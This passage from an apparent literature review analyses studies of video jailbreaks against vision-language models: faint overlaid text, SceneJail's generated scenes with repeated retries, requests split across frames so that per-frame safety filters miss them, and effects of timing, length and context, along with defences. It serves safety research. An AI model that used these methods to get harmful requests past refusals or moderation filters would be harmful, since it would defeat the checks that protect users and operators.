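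At full opacity, the rate equals that of the same method without footage. Either the moving background made no difference, or the paper reports one result twice. Either way, even the lowest rate with text, 31.9%, is not far below the rate without footage, so ordinary footage behind the words gave the model little protection.

Wang, He and colleagues tested only one open model this way, with 7 billion parameters. They call the faint text stealthy but did not ask viewers whether they could see it. A moderator might well notice a pale caption that stays on screen for the whole clip. The text also appeared in every frame, so the test does not cover a request shown only briefly in a long video.

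### When the scene makes the request look normal

The MSVD clips were unrelated to the requests. Chen and colleagues asked whether a model is more likely to answer a request when the footage suits it. Their system, SceneJail, generates a short video of someone doing an activity and places the request on an object in the scene that could carry writing, such as a whiteboard in a cookery school for the sourdough example. This is meant to make the model treat the request as part of the activity instead of judging it separately.

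SceneJail has two versions. One displays the full request throughout, and the other splits it into consecutive pieces so that no frame contains all of it. If the model refuses, the system tries again with a different typed instruction or a different scene, up to 25 times per request.

| Model | HADES, full | HADES, split | SafeBench, full | SafeBench, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models (average) | 94.0% | 91.0% | 80.5% | 77.2% |
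| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 82.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| All eight (average) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 76.6% |

Splitting the request lowered the attack's success rate by about three points on the open models and did not lower it on the two proprietary ones. Models can now join a short sentence shown in pieces, even if they had trouble with text spread over several frames in 2025. This was an easy case, because the videos lasted five seconds and the pieces came in order. Each version also had its own series of tries, which could make up for the split text being slightly harder to read.

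Most of the answers that Chen and colleagues counted were probably harmful. Five people assessed each of 300 answers per version, and a majority judged 91.0% of the full-display answers and 91.3% of the split-display answers harmful. Llama Guard 3 had classified 94.3% and 91.3% of the same answers as harmful.

The comparison with earlier attacks is less fair because only SceneJail could adapt to a refusal and try again. On HADES, SceneJail with full display beat the reworded frames of Wang, He and colleagues by 29 points.

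### How much comes from the scene and how much from repeated tries

Chen and colleagues ran ablations on three of the open models, using HADES and the full display. The second column of the table gives the maximum number of different attempts each condition allows.

| Condition | Most tries | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White background | probably 1 | 11.6% | 24.9% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
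| Suitable scenes, one plain instruction | 5 | 58.1% | 62.8% | 78.3% | 66.4% |
| Up to five suitable scenes, one try in each | 5 | 73.7% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| One suitable scene, up to five instructions | 5 | 85.9% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 78.2% |
| Random scenes, varied instructions | 25 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 69.2% |
| Full method | 25 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.3% |

They compare the white background with random scenes and attribute the rise of almost 30 points to the presence of a scene. They say the white-background test kept the search for a better typed instruction, but its three results match, to the second decimal place, those of an ordinary repeated-frame attack elsewhere in the paper, which involved no such search. If these are the same results, the 30 points combine the effect of the scene with that of up to 25 tries.

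A rough calculation shows how much repeated tries could explain. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, p is 0.116 on a white background. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 46% after five tries and 95% after 25, which is as high as the full method reached. But a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so this calculation probably overstates the effect of repetition.

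Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 58% of the requests when the system could change only the scene and had five tries. Under generous assumptions, repetition alone could produce a rate of 46%, so the scene probably made some difference. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the same calculation gives 76%, and the measured rate was 63%, so repetition alone could explain the result. InternVL3.5-38B complied with 82% of requests on a plain white background, and none of the conditions with five tries did better, so there is no sign that the scene helped with that model.

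Comparing random scenes with the full method looks fairer, since both allow 25 tries. The full method did better by 25 points on average, but it also learns from earlier successes within a scene, which is impossible when every scene is new. The 25-point gain therefore partly reflects this learning, as well as the benefit of a scene that suits the request.

No condition combines a scene with a single try, so the size of the scene's own effect is unknown. It is plausible that the surroundings can change a model's response, and the results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B support this. The 91.5% figure instead measures how often a user who keeps trying eventually gets an answer. That threat is also realistic, because successful attacks took an average of only 2.5 tries with full display and 2.1 with split display.

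### What a check on single frames can miss

One possible defence is to inspect the frames before the model answers. Chen and colleagues tested two such filters on the six open models. In the first, the target model examines each frame, and the system blocks the video if the model finds any frame unsafe. The second uses a version of Llama Guard 3 that accepts images and examines each frame together with the typed prompt. The researchers also tried adding a warning to the typed prompt, telling the model to refuse unsafe questions.

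| Defence | Full display | Split display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| Target model examines each frame | 0.04% | 72.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision examines each frame | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| Warning in the typed prompt | 44.8% | 45.3% |

The first row of filter results shows that splitting a request across frames helps it get past the filter. When a single frame contained the whole request, the filter blocked nearly every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. When no frame contained the whole request, 72.3% of the attacks still succeeded, with rates between 56% and 89% for individual models. The filter did stop some split requests, presumably because one piece contained a revealing word. In the sourdough example, "bake sourdough" might be enough to trigger the filter, while "How do I" would not.

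The second filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, blocked almost nothing even when the full request was readable in every frame, so splitting the request across frames does not explain its failure. It mostly failed to recognise written requests in images at all. The six target models could recognise them when instructed to look for harmful text, but answered the same requests without that instruction.

The limitation of the first filter follows from how it combines its results. Suppose it gives each frame a harm score s, and the system blocks a video if the highest score exceeds a threshold τ:

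max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N) > τ

If a request is split into harmless pieces across frames, every frame gets a low score, so the maximum is also low. The operator could lower the threshold τ until the filter blocks "bake sourdough", but the filter would then also block a bakery's menu. Checking more frames does not help, because the extra frames contain the same pieces.

The order of the frames has no effect on the maximum either. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) proves this for filters that screen the output of video generators. Such a filter must give the same result for a clip and any reshuffled version of it, so if it accepts a harmless reshuffled version, it must also accept the harmful original. With text, the same three frames can read "the dog chased the cat" or "the cat chased the dog", depending on their order.

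The problem occurs in practice with video. For 25% of the targets in one category, action sequences, ordinary prompts produced clips that were harmful as a whole even though every frame passed the filter. The same study distinguishes these from clips that pass only because the filter skipped the harmful frames, a failure that checking every frame would catch.

A warning in the typed prompt works differently because the model applies it to the video as a whole. It roughly halved SceneJail's success, whether or not the text was split across frames. Wang, He and colleagues tested a more specific instruction to look for harmful text in images and video frames and refuse if there is any. This lowered success from 25.0% to zero on repeated-frame videos, but only from 38.8% to 26.3% on reworded frames, although each frame contained a complete request. So attacks can survive a check for reasons other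 than how they distribute the text.

Neither group reports how often its defences reject harmless videos. This matters because lectures and advertisements contain a lot of text, and a filter that blocked every complete question on a slide would do just as well against requests displayed in full. The first filter at least does not block all text, since most of the split requests got past it.

A filter could avoid the weakness of single-frame checks by joining the text from all the sampled frames in order and checking it as one message. Chen and colleagues did not test this. The filter would need the same frames as the model, because otherwise it might miss a piece of text that the model reads. Another option is to check the answer, where the harmful content appears in plain text however the video presented the request. Llama Guard 3 labelled most of the SceneJail answers harmful when it acted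 as judge, which is encouraging, but it had also received the original request in writing. A deployed filter would have only the answer and a harmless typed prompt, unless it could also read the video.

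## Whether models refuse less for video than for images

Wang, He and colleagues claim that video itself weakens refusal, as do Kang and colleagues. By their account, a model that refuses a harmful request shown in a picture is more likely to comply when the same material is shown as a video. The claim is hard to test because a video usually contains more frames and scenes than a picture. Some groups compare video with typed text instead, which gives little evidence about how video compares with pictures. Most also report attack success rates, which measure refusal only indirectly.

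### One picture, shown once or four times

In the simplest test, Wang, He and colleagues gave five models a single image, and then a four-frame video that repeated the image. They used six types of image, including FigStep images, which display the request as text. The three open models received 2,000 requests each, and the two proprietary ones, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received 160. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five models.

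| Type of picture | One image | Same image in four frames | Models with a higher rate for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated picture, request typed | 4.5% | 4.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Picture with adversarial noise | 6.7% | 5.6% | 1 of 5 |
| Generated picture of the topic | 7.7% | 7.3% | 1 of 5 |
| Key phrase as text | 12.5% | 13.3% | 4 of 5 |
| Generated picture with key phrase | 24.0% | 22.7% | 2 of 5 |
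| FigStep | 25.9% | 28.6% | 5 of 5 |

Over all six types, the average was 13.6% for images and 13.7% for videos. The rate was higher for video in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and picture type, lower in 13 and unchanged in two.

Wang, He and colleagues conclude that repeated images tend to be more effective than single ones. The effect is probably real for FigStep, their main example. The rate rose in every model when Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and it still rose by 2.8 and 6.0 points in the two Qwen models when GPT-4o-mini judged them instead. Both Qwen models were also less likely to begin an answer with a phrase such as "I am sorry" when the FigStep image came as a video.

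Switching from images to video does not increase harmful answers for all pictures, or even for all pictures containing text. With the key phrase alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 13 of the 160 requests as images and 5 as videos. When a generated picture accompanied the phrase, the number fell from 24 as images to 14 as videos. The samples are small, but both decreases are larger than the model's increase with FigStep, which was two requests.

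Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Defense*, provide a rough second check. They tested four open models on VLGuard, an existing set of harmful images, and on still videos made from its harmful images. They report a defence success rate, the share of answers that are refusals or otherwise harmless, and subtracting it from 100% gives the attack success rate. For three models, the attack success rates for videos were within about three points of the rate for images, whatever the number of frames. The fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave harmful answers to 43% of the images and 47% to 49% of the videos. The image and video results come from different experiments and may not cover the same items, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a difference.

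A still picture repeated four times is hardly a video, though, so using one may underestimate the effect of real footage. When Wang, He and colleagues asked two Qwen models whether the input was an image or a video, the models gave "video" a higher probability if the text changed from frame to frame than if all the frames were identical.

### Videos made of several clips

Kang and colleagues used moving footage. For each of 1,460 harmful requests in 13 categories, they generated four two-second clips of different scenes related to the request. For a request about sourdough, the clips might show a jar of starter, a baker kneading dough, a loaf in an oven and a queue outside a bakery. They joined the clips into an eight-second video and made a second version with the request written along the bottom, making 2,920 videos in total. Models received four frames per second, or eight frames per clip.

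In one test, the harmful request was typed and the video contained no added text. In the other, the harmful request appeared only in the video and the typed query was benign. The typed prompts in both tests were designed to get past refusals, which probably helps explain why success rates are high even with a single clip.

| Model | Typed, 1 clip | Typed, 4 clips | In video, 1 clip | In video, 4 clips |
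|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.8% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.7% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.7% | 57.6% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.5% | 57.4% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.9% | 64.0% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.2% | 58.1% | 64.0% | 65.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.0% | 62.7% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 66.6% | 66.9% | 49.9% | 50.7% |
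| Average | 56.7% | 64.6% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

Every model had a higher rate with four clips than with one in both tests, so the direction of the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the increase varies widely. It is 18 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with typed requests and 0.3 points, or four requests, for LLaVA-Video-7B. When the request appears in the video, the average increase is three points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B accounts for almost half of that.

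The low-risk requests for legal, financial and health advice do not explain the increase. With typed requests, the average rate rose by 20 points for illegal activity (from 43% to 63%) and by 18 points for hate speech (from 23% to 41%), compared with the overall increase of eight points.

Adding clips also adds frames, but the number of frames seems to matter little here. Kang and colleagues doubled the number of frames per second for four Qwen models, and no model's rate on four-clip videos changed by more than a point. They also repeated part of the experiment with clips from a different video generator, and four clips again gave the highest rate in seven of eight comparisons.

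The results for proprietary models are weaker. When the request was in the video, going from one clip to five raised the rate from 34% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 26% to 23% for GPT-5-mini. With typed requests, the rate changed by less than two points for both models.

These results suggest that a variety of related scenes makes some models more compliant. They do not show whether models refuse less for video than for images, because every condition so far uses video.

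### The same frames as images

To compare video with images, Kang and colleagues took the videos with the request written in them and gave four models the frames as separate images. As further controls, they used a video that repeated an image of the written request, without any footage, and a video that played a single clip two, three or four times, with the request written on it.

| Model | Frames as images | Repeated-frame video, text only | One clip repeated | Varied clips |
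|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.9% | 72.3% | 55.0% | 72.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5% | 64.7% | 44.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33.4% | 40.8% | 28.3% | 49.9% |

The rates are averages over videos of different lengths. Kang and colleagues conclude from them that models are more vulnerable to video than to images, to moving video than to still video, and to varied scenes than to repeated ones.

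The strongest evidence is for the difference between video and images. Varied clips jailbroke all four models more often than separate images did, by 14 to 26 points. Variety can't be the main reason, because the gap was already 12 to 17 points with a single clip. The number of images also made little difference, since the rates were nearly the same for 8 and 32.

Even so, this gap is much larger than the one Wang, He and colleagues found. They also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the attack's success rate rose by only 3.7 points when a FigStep image became a video. The two experiments differ in more than the use of real footage. Users submit eight or more separate pictures less often than they submit one, and a model may handle such a set differently. The software may also compress video frames more than separate images, so the model might receive less detail about the harmful scenes. Finally,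 the typed query refers to a video, so it fitted the image test less well if Kang and colleagues kept that wording.

The evidence that motion itself reduces refusals is weak. Moving footage added about nine points over the repeated-frame video in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Video-7B, but only 0.3 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.1 in InternVL3.5-8B. Even these gains can't be attributed to motion alone, because the repeated-frame video contains no footage, so the varied clips also add harmful scenes and variety. To isolate motion, an experimenter would have to compare a moving clip with a single frozen frame from it, keeping the clip's text.

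The repeated clip is the most puzzling condition. It did worse than separate images in three of the four models, although it is a video and it moves. It also did worse than the same clip played once:

| Model | One clip, played once | Same clip, played twice | Two different clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.0% | 62.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4% | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% | 45.4% | 64.9% |
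| LLaVA-Video-7B | 49.9% | 28.4% | 50.0% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two columns to variety, but the repeated clip is a poor baseline for measuring that effect. A clip played once has no more variety than the same clip played twice, yet it succeeded 7 to 22 points more often. Either repetition itself lowers the success rate, for which there is no obvious reason, or something else about the set-up changed. The increase from one clip to four is a better guide to the effect of variety, and it averages 3.5 points for these four models when the request is in the video.

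### A safety check on one frame

Kang and colleagues also tested a filter that relies on the difference between the formats. It gives the target model one random frame of the video as an image, with an instruction to check whether the frame is safe. If the model refuses, the system blocks the video. A single frame was enough to read the request because it was written along the bottom of the video.

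The filter reduced the average success rate on four-clip videos from 67.3% to 17.4%. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models are stricter with images. The result fits that view, but the filter also tells the model to look for harm, which may explain part of the drop. Their comparison includes AdaShield, an existing defence that adds a similar instruction to the prompt but leaves the video unchanged.

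| Model | No defence | Safety instruction with the video | One frame checked as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.3% | 73.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 50.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Average | 67.3% | 29.5% | 17.4% |

The instruction alone accounts for about 38 of the 50 points. At most, the remaining 12 could be due to the image format, and they come from two models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the instruction hardly worked with the video, while the image check more than halved the rate. LLaVA-Video-7B did equally well with either defence, and InternVL3.5-8B did better with the video.

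Even the 12 points may not all come from the format. The filter has the model judge a picture as a separate task. With AdaShield, the model has to check the video and respond to the request in the same answer, and the request is worded to discourage refusal. A fairer test would compare the one-frame check with a separate check of the whole video. Like Chen and colleagues, Kang and colleagues do not report how often their filter blocks harmless videos.

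### Video compared with text alone

Experiments that compare video with no video show larger differences. Sun and colleagues built VideoSafetyEval, a benchmark of about 11,400 video-question pairs. They collected the videos online and sorted them into 19 types of harm. A third of the pairs combine a harmful video with a harmful question, a third combine a harmless video with a harmful question, and the rest use safe questions to detect needless refusals.

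They tested 21 models on the pairs with harmful videos and harmful questions, with and without the video, and report that including the video cut the defence success rate by an average of 34.2% in relative terms. GPT-4o's rate, for example, fell from 98.4% to 73.0%, a loss of about a quarter. Converted to attack success rates, the average over the 21 models rose 23 points, from 30.5% without video to 53.4% with it.

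| Model | Question alone | With harmful video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.0% | 21.8% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 24.7% | 30.2% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 10.7% | 81.6% |

The rate of harmful answers rose in all 21 models, including the two proprietary ones, so adding a video clearly can weaken a model's safety. The result does not show that an image would have weakened it less. It is also unclear whether the harmful footage caused the increase. When Sun and colleagues paired harmful questions with harmless videos, VideoLLaMA3-2B gave harmful answers in 78.5% of cases. Those were different questions, but the rate is so close to the 81.6% with harmful videos that having any video at all probably explains most of the change in that model. The content seems to matter more in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave harmful answers to 28% of the questions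 alone, 33% of the set with harmless videos and 43% of the set with harmful ones.

VA-SafetyBench has a similar limitation. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built this benchmark in *SEA* from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, leaving out the low-risk requests for advice. They compared the original text request with three kinds of video: generated footage of the topic, an animation of the key phrase, and generated footage with the key phrase shown at the end.

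| Model | Text only | Footage | Key phrase | Footage and key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 40.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 18.2% | 15.6% | 34.4% | 69.3% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 15.7% | 24.8% | 20.8% | 42.3% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B | 7.3% | 24.4% | 43.7% | 52.3% |

The increase for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 6% to 71%, is among the largest in this literature, but part of it may come from the wording, since the text test used harmful queries and the video tests used benign ones. Each item comes from an image benchmark, so it would be fairly easy to run the matching images on the same four models and compare video with images, which the text baseline can't do.

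Some of the lower rates reflect poor understanding rather than caution. Lu and colleagues found that models often misread the videos that contained only footage or only a key phrase, and so gave safe answers. This might explain why footage lowered the rate for Qwen2-VL-2B.

Zhang and colleagues kept the typed query the same to avoid the problem of wording. They measured refusals directly, using 5,020 videos from three benchmarks, including VA-SafetyBench. When they added a harmful video to a harmful query, the average refusal rate across six open models fell from 77% to 53%, and the attack success rate rose from 14% to 36%.

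| Model | Refusal, text | Refusal, with video | Attack success, text | Attack success, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.0% | 56.0% | 10.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.0% | 61.9% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 81.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% | 34.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7% | 53.1% | 9.0% | 35.7% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 73.2% | 24.0% | 16.9% | 64.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.9% | 69.5% | 24.7% | 20.2% |

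This is good evidence that video usually weakens refusal compared with text, because the query already states the harmful aim and the video only adds to it. MiniCPM-o-4.5 is an exception and became slightly safer with video. Its sister model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, behaved very differently, which suggests that accepting video does not have to weaken refusal.

A text baseline can also mislead when the query depends on the footage. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 91% of the benign queries without any video, compared with 14% when the harmful video was present. Since the queries themselves were harmless, the model was probably explaining that it had no video to look at, and the judge counted this as a refusal. The same problem may affect VideoSafetyEval wherever a harmful question refers to something in the footage, because a question that the model can't answer without the video will count as a defence success.

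### From one frame to nine

A smaller experiment by Sun and colleagues is more useful for comparing video with images, although they presented it mainly as a test of how complex content affects safety. They gave four open models the middle frame of a video as an image, nine frames tiled into a single image, or nine frames as a video. The table shows their results, converted to attack success rates, and the rates for the question alone from their main test.

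| Model | Question alone | Middle frame | Nine frames in one image | Nine frames as video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.9% | 26.5% | 35.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.9% | 35.4% | 36.5% | 39.9% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 10.7% | 64.9% | 71.2% | 76.8% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 11.8% | 44.4% | 56.2% | 66.6% |
| Average | 18.3% | 42.8% | 49.8% | 55.2% |

On average, a single still frame raised the rate by 24 points. Showing more of the footage in one image added seven points, and presenting it as a video added another five. If the items in the two tests are comparable, about two-thirds of the difference between text and video appears with a single still frame.

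That share depends a lot on the model. VideoLLaMA3-2B lost most of its caution with the first frame, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed little until it received more of the footage. The last step, from a tiled image to a video, is the closest to a pure change of format, and it raised the rate in all four models, by 2 to 10 points. But a tile is much smaller than a full frame, so part of the increase could come from the footage being easier to make out in the video.

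This result lies between Wang, He and colleagues' finding of almost no average difference for a still picture and Kang and colleagues' finding of a 14 to 26 point gap for footage with a written request. The video format probably has a modest effect on open models, at least with real footage. The larger estimate should be replicated with matched prompts and resolution, especially because one of the study's control conditions gave strange results. The only direct comparison for proprietary models is the one with repeated pictures, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to be safer with video.

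### Models that accept only images

Each experiment that compares images with video gives both to the same model, so the results concern the type of input and not the type of model. People sometimes say instead that video models refuse less than image models, but none of these experiments compares a video-language model with a separate model that accepts only still images.

Results from separate models would also be hard to interpret, because the models differ in their training as well as in the inputs they accept. Sun and colleagues' text-only results give an idea of how much training matters. VideoLLaMA3-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 12% and 28% of the same typed questions, although both use Qwen2.5-7B as their language model. Qwen2.5-7B itself did so for about 36%. Sun and colleagues compared 13 video models with the text models they were built on, and found that eight were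 safer on typed questions and five were less safe.

A fair test would be to train two versions of one text model on the same safety data, one with images only and one with images and video, and then give both the same pictures. If the version trained on video refused fewer of them, learning to handle video would have weakened its refusals in general. If both versions refused equally many pictures but the video version did worse on footage, the weakness would be specific to video input.

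## How length, frame count and position change the answer

The models that Kang and colleagues tested complied more often when a video had four clips than when it had one, but a four-clip video also lasts longer and supplies more frames. The claim that longer videos are riskier can refer to the video's duration, the number of frames the model receives, the share of the time that harmful material is on screen, or when that material appears.

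Lengthening the video around a harmful clip reduces the number of harmful frames if the software samples a fixed number of frames, but only adds harmless frames if it samples at a fixed rate. Suppose that sourdough is again the forbidden subject and that a ten-second clip about it sits in a ten-minute cookery programme. Software that always samples 32 frames takes all 32 from the clip when the user uploads it alone, but only about half a frame on average when it is part of the programme. Software that samples one frame per second takes ten frames from the clip in both cases, and another 590 from the rest of the programme when the user uploads the whole programme.

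The table compares four experiments: a frame-count test by Liu and colleagues, the multi-clip videos of Kang and colleagues, a test of written requests by Zhou and colleagues, and the inserted clips in the follow-up by Cao and colleagues.

| Experiment | Length | Frames received | Share of time with harmful material | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-count test | 10 seconds | 1 to 64 | 100% | Harmful answers |
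| Multi-clip videos | 2 to 10 seconds | 8 to 40 | 100% | Harmful answers |
| Written requests | 5 seconds | 50 | 20% to 100% | Harmful answers and refusals |
| Inserted clips | About 136 seconds | 32 | 3% | Omission |

Only the last experiment placed a small amount of harmful material in a much larger amount of ordinary footage, and it did not measure whether models refuse. The experiments on harmful answers used videos of ten seconds or less.

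### More frames from the same ten seconds

Liu and colleagues changed only the number of frames, giving four large models between 1 and 64 evenly spaced frames from the same ten-second videos. Two of their results appear below as attack success rates, alongside the rates from their main experiment, which used 16 frames.

| Model and query | 1 frame | 16 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, benign query | 66.9% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
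| LLaVA-Video-72B, harmful query | 52.0% | 67.0% | 72.0% |

Each rate is based on 1,132 videos, so chance is very unlikely to explain rises of 10 and 20 points from the first column to the last. Liu and colleagues call the increase for Qwen2.5-VL-72B nearly linear, but the first 15 extra frames added 7.1 points and the next 48 added only 3.2. The gain per doubling of the frame count is closer to constant, at about 1.8 points up to 16 frames and 1.6 after that. For LLaVA-Video-72B, the gain per doubling falls from about 3.8 points to 2.5.

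Liu and colleagues treat the one-frame condition as a still image and report that video inputs have an attack success rate 8.6% higher on average. That figure combines the effect of the video format with the effect of seeing more of the footage. For benign queries, part of the increase may reflect better understanding. A model that receives one frame may be unable to tell what "the thing in the video" is, and then its answer will probably be harmless. This explanation is less convincing for LLaVA-Video-72B, because the harmful query already states the aim.

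The test provides no evidence about duration. At 64 frames, the model receives more than six frames per second, all from footage made to illustrate the harmful request. If the software sampled 64 frames evenly from an hour-long programme, they would be about 56 seconds apart, and at most one would come from a ten-second clip. Nearly all the frames would be harmless, and it is unclear whether adding more harmless frames would raise or lower the attack success rate.

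Extra frames may matter only when they show something new. Kang and colleagues found that, as with their four-clip videos, doubling the frame rate of single two-second clips changed the rates of four Qwen models by less than a percentage point. Neighbouring frames look much alike in such a short clip, whereas more can happen in ten seconds. The rates may also have had less room to rise because the prompts were designed to get past refusals.

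The repeated-frame videos of Kang and colleagues come closest to isolating duration, and over the short range they covered, length alone made no clear difference. The videos showed the same written request for two, four, six or eight seconds, always at four frames per second, so a longer video only added copies of the same picture. From two seconds to eight, the attack success rate rose by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.1 for InternVL3.5-8B, and fell by 2.8 for LLaVA-Video-7B.

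Adding new scenes also eventually had less effect. When Kang and colleagues added a fifth clip, extending the videos to ten seconds, the rates of the four open models changed by less than two points in either direction. They did not test longer videos, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### Where a short request appears

Zhou and colleagues tested position by showing a written request at the start, middle or end of five-second videos with a plain white background. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, received all 50 frames, so sampling could not miss the request. The table gives the attack success rate, with the refusal rate in brackets.

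| Time on screen | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 38% (63%) | 46% (54%) | 48% (52%) |
| 2 seconds | 42% (58%) | 48% (54%) | 46% (54%) |
| 3 seconds | 44% (58%) | 42% (52%) | 44% (55%) |
| 4 seconds | 40% (58%) | 42% (56%) | 42% (55%) |
| 5 seconds (whole video) | 42% (61%) | 42% (61%) | 42% (61%) |

The one-second row might suggest that a late request works better than an early one. But each rate rests on only 50 requests from HADES. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n requests is:

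√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.42 and n = 50, the standard error is about seven percentage points. A 95% interval around 42% runs from about 28% to 56%, which includes every success rate in the table.

The largest difference between positions, 38% at the start against 48% at the end, amounts to five requests out of 50. The same 50 requests presumably appeared in each position, so a fairer test is to count how many changed outcome. The evidence for a position effect would be strongest if exactly five changed, all from failure at the start to success at the end. If position made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability that all five went the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, or about 6%. That just misses the usual 5% threshold, and the evidence would be weaker if more requests changed and some went the other way. Choosing the largest of several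 differences to test weakens it further.

The ranking of positions also varies between versions of the test. Averaged over display times, a request shown alone worked best at the end. When a written conversation came before the request, the end was the worst position, whether or not the conversation was related to the request.

The experiment therefore does not demonstrate an effect of position. An early request shown alone drew more refusals at every display time from one to four seconds, which hints at an effect, but the refusal rates come from the same answers as the success rates, so they are not independent support. If the true success rates were 38% and 48%, a test would need about 380 requests per position for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. HADES contains 750 requests, so this test is feasible.

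Shortening the display time had no clear effect either. A request shown for one second, or a fifth of the frames, succeeded about as often as one shown throughout. This may not hold for short clips in ordinary footage, because the other frames here were blank white and a fifth is a much larger share than the 3% that a four-second clip takes up in a video of about two minutes.

If the model answered each of the 50 requests once, every refusal rate would be a multiple of 2%, so rates of 63%, 61% and 55% are impossible. The refusal and success rates for the whole-video condition also add up to 103%, although no answer should count as both.

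The likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues collected five answers to each request, as in their main experiments, where one harmful answer was enough for a success. If they calculated the refusal rate from all 250 answers, it could change in steps of 0.4 percentage points. A request with four refusals and one harmful answer would then count as a success, but its four refusals would still count towards the refusal rate. They do not state how they calculated the refusal rate, so this is an inference.

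### What surrounds the request

A harmful segment in a real video would have other material around it. Zhou and colleagues approximated this with text by showing a conversation, either about scenery or about the subject of the request, on screen before the request itself. The fairest comparison is between five-second videos that show the request in the final second and differ only in the first four.

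| First four seconds | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 48% | 52% |
| Unrelated conversation | 34% | 64% |
| Related conversation | 64% | 34% |

The gap between the two conversations is 30 points, or 15 requests. That is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The differences from the blank version are seven and eight requests, so it is less certain that unrelated text makes the model more careful or that related text makes it less careful. Averaged over display times, unrelated text raised refusals by 10 points in the layout that ended with the request, 6 points in the layout with blank time on both sides, and 2 points in the layout that began with text.

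The unrelated conversation is the condition most like benign footage, and there is no sign that it helped hide the request. Another model wrote the related conversation's questions and answers to lead up to the request, which may make the final question look like a natural continuation. The related conversation's effect is evidence that context matters, but not that harmless padding weakens refusal.

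Chen and colleagues had more success with unrelated scenes than with a white background, but their comparison probably included the effect of many more tries. Zhou and colleagues also compared a white background with generated footage that suited a related conversation. They gave every piece of text equal time and tested two models on HADES and VLJailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Model and request set | White background | Matching footage |
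|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, HADES | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, VLJailbreakBench | 84% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, HADES | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VLJailbreakBench | 52% | 90% |

Three of these changes involve four requests or fewer. The fourth involves 19, which is too many to dismiss, but that model's results barely changed on the other set of requests. Matching footage can apparently make a large difference in some cases, but it is not clear which ones.

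The first figure in this table, 86% harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-Plus on HADES requests, also conflicts with the 64% in the earlier test, although both tests used a related conversation on a white background for five seconds. The request was shown for a full second in the earlier test, and would have been shown for a little under half a second in this one if every part of the video got equal time. Either the shorter display made the attack more effective, or something else differed between the tests. The request shown alone also succeeded in 42% of cases in one test and 52% in another. That unexplained 10-point difference is as large as the biggest gap between positions, which is another reason to treat the position results with caution.

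### Timing or repeated tries

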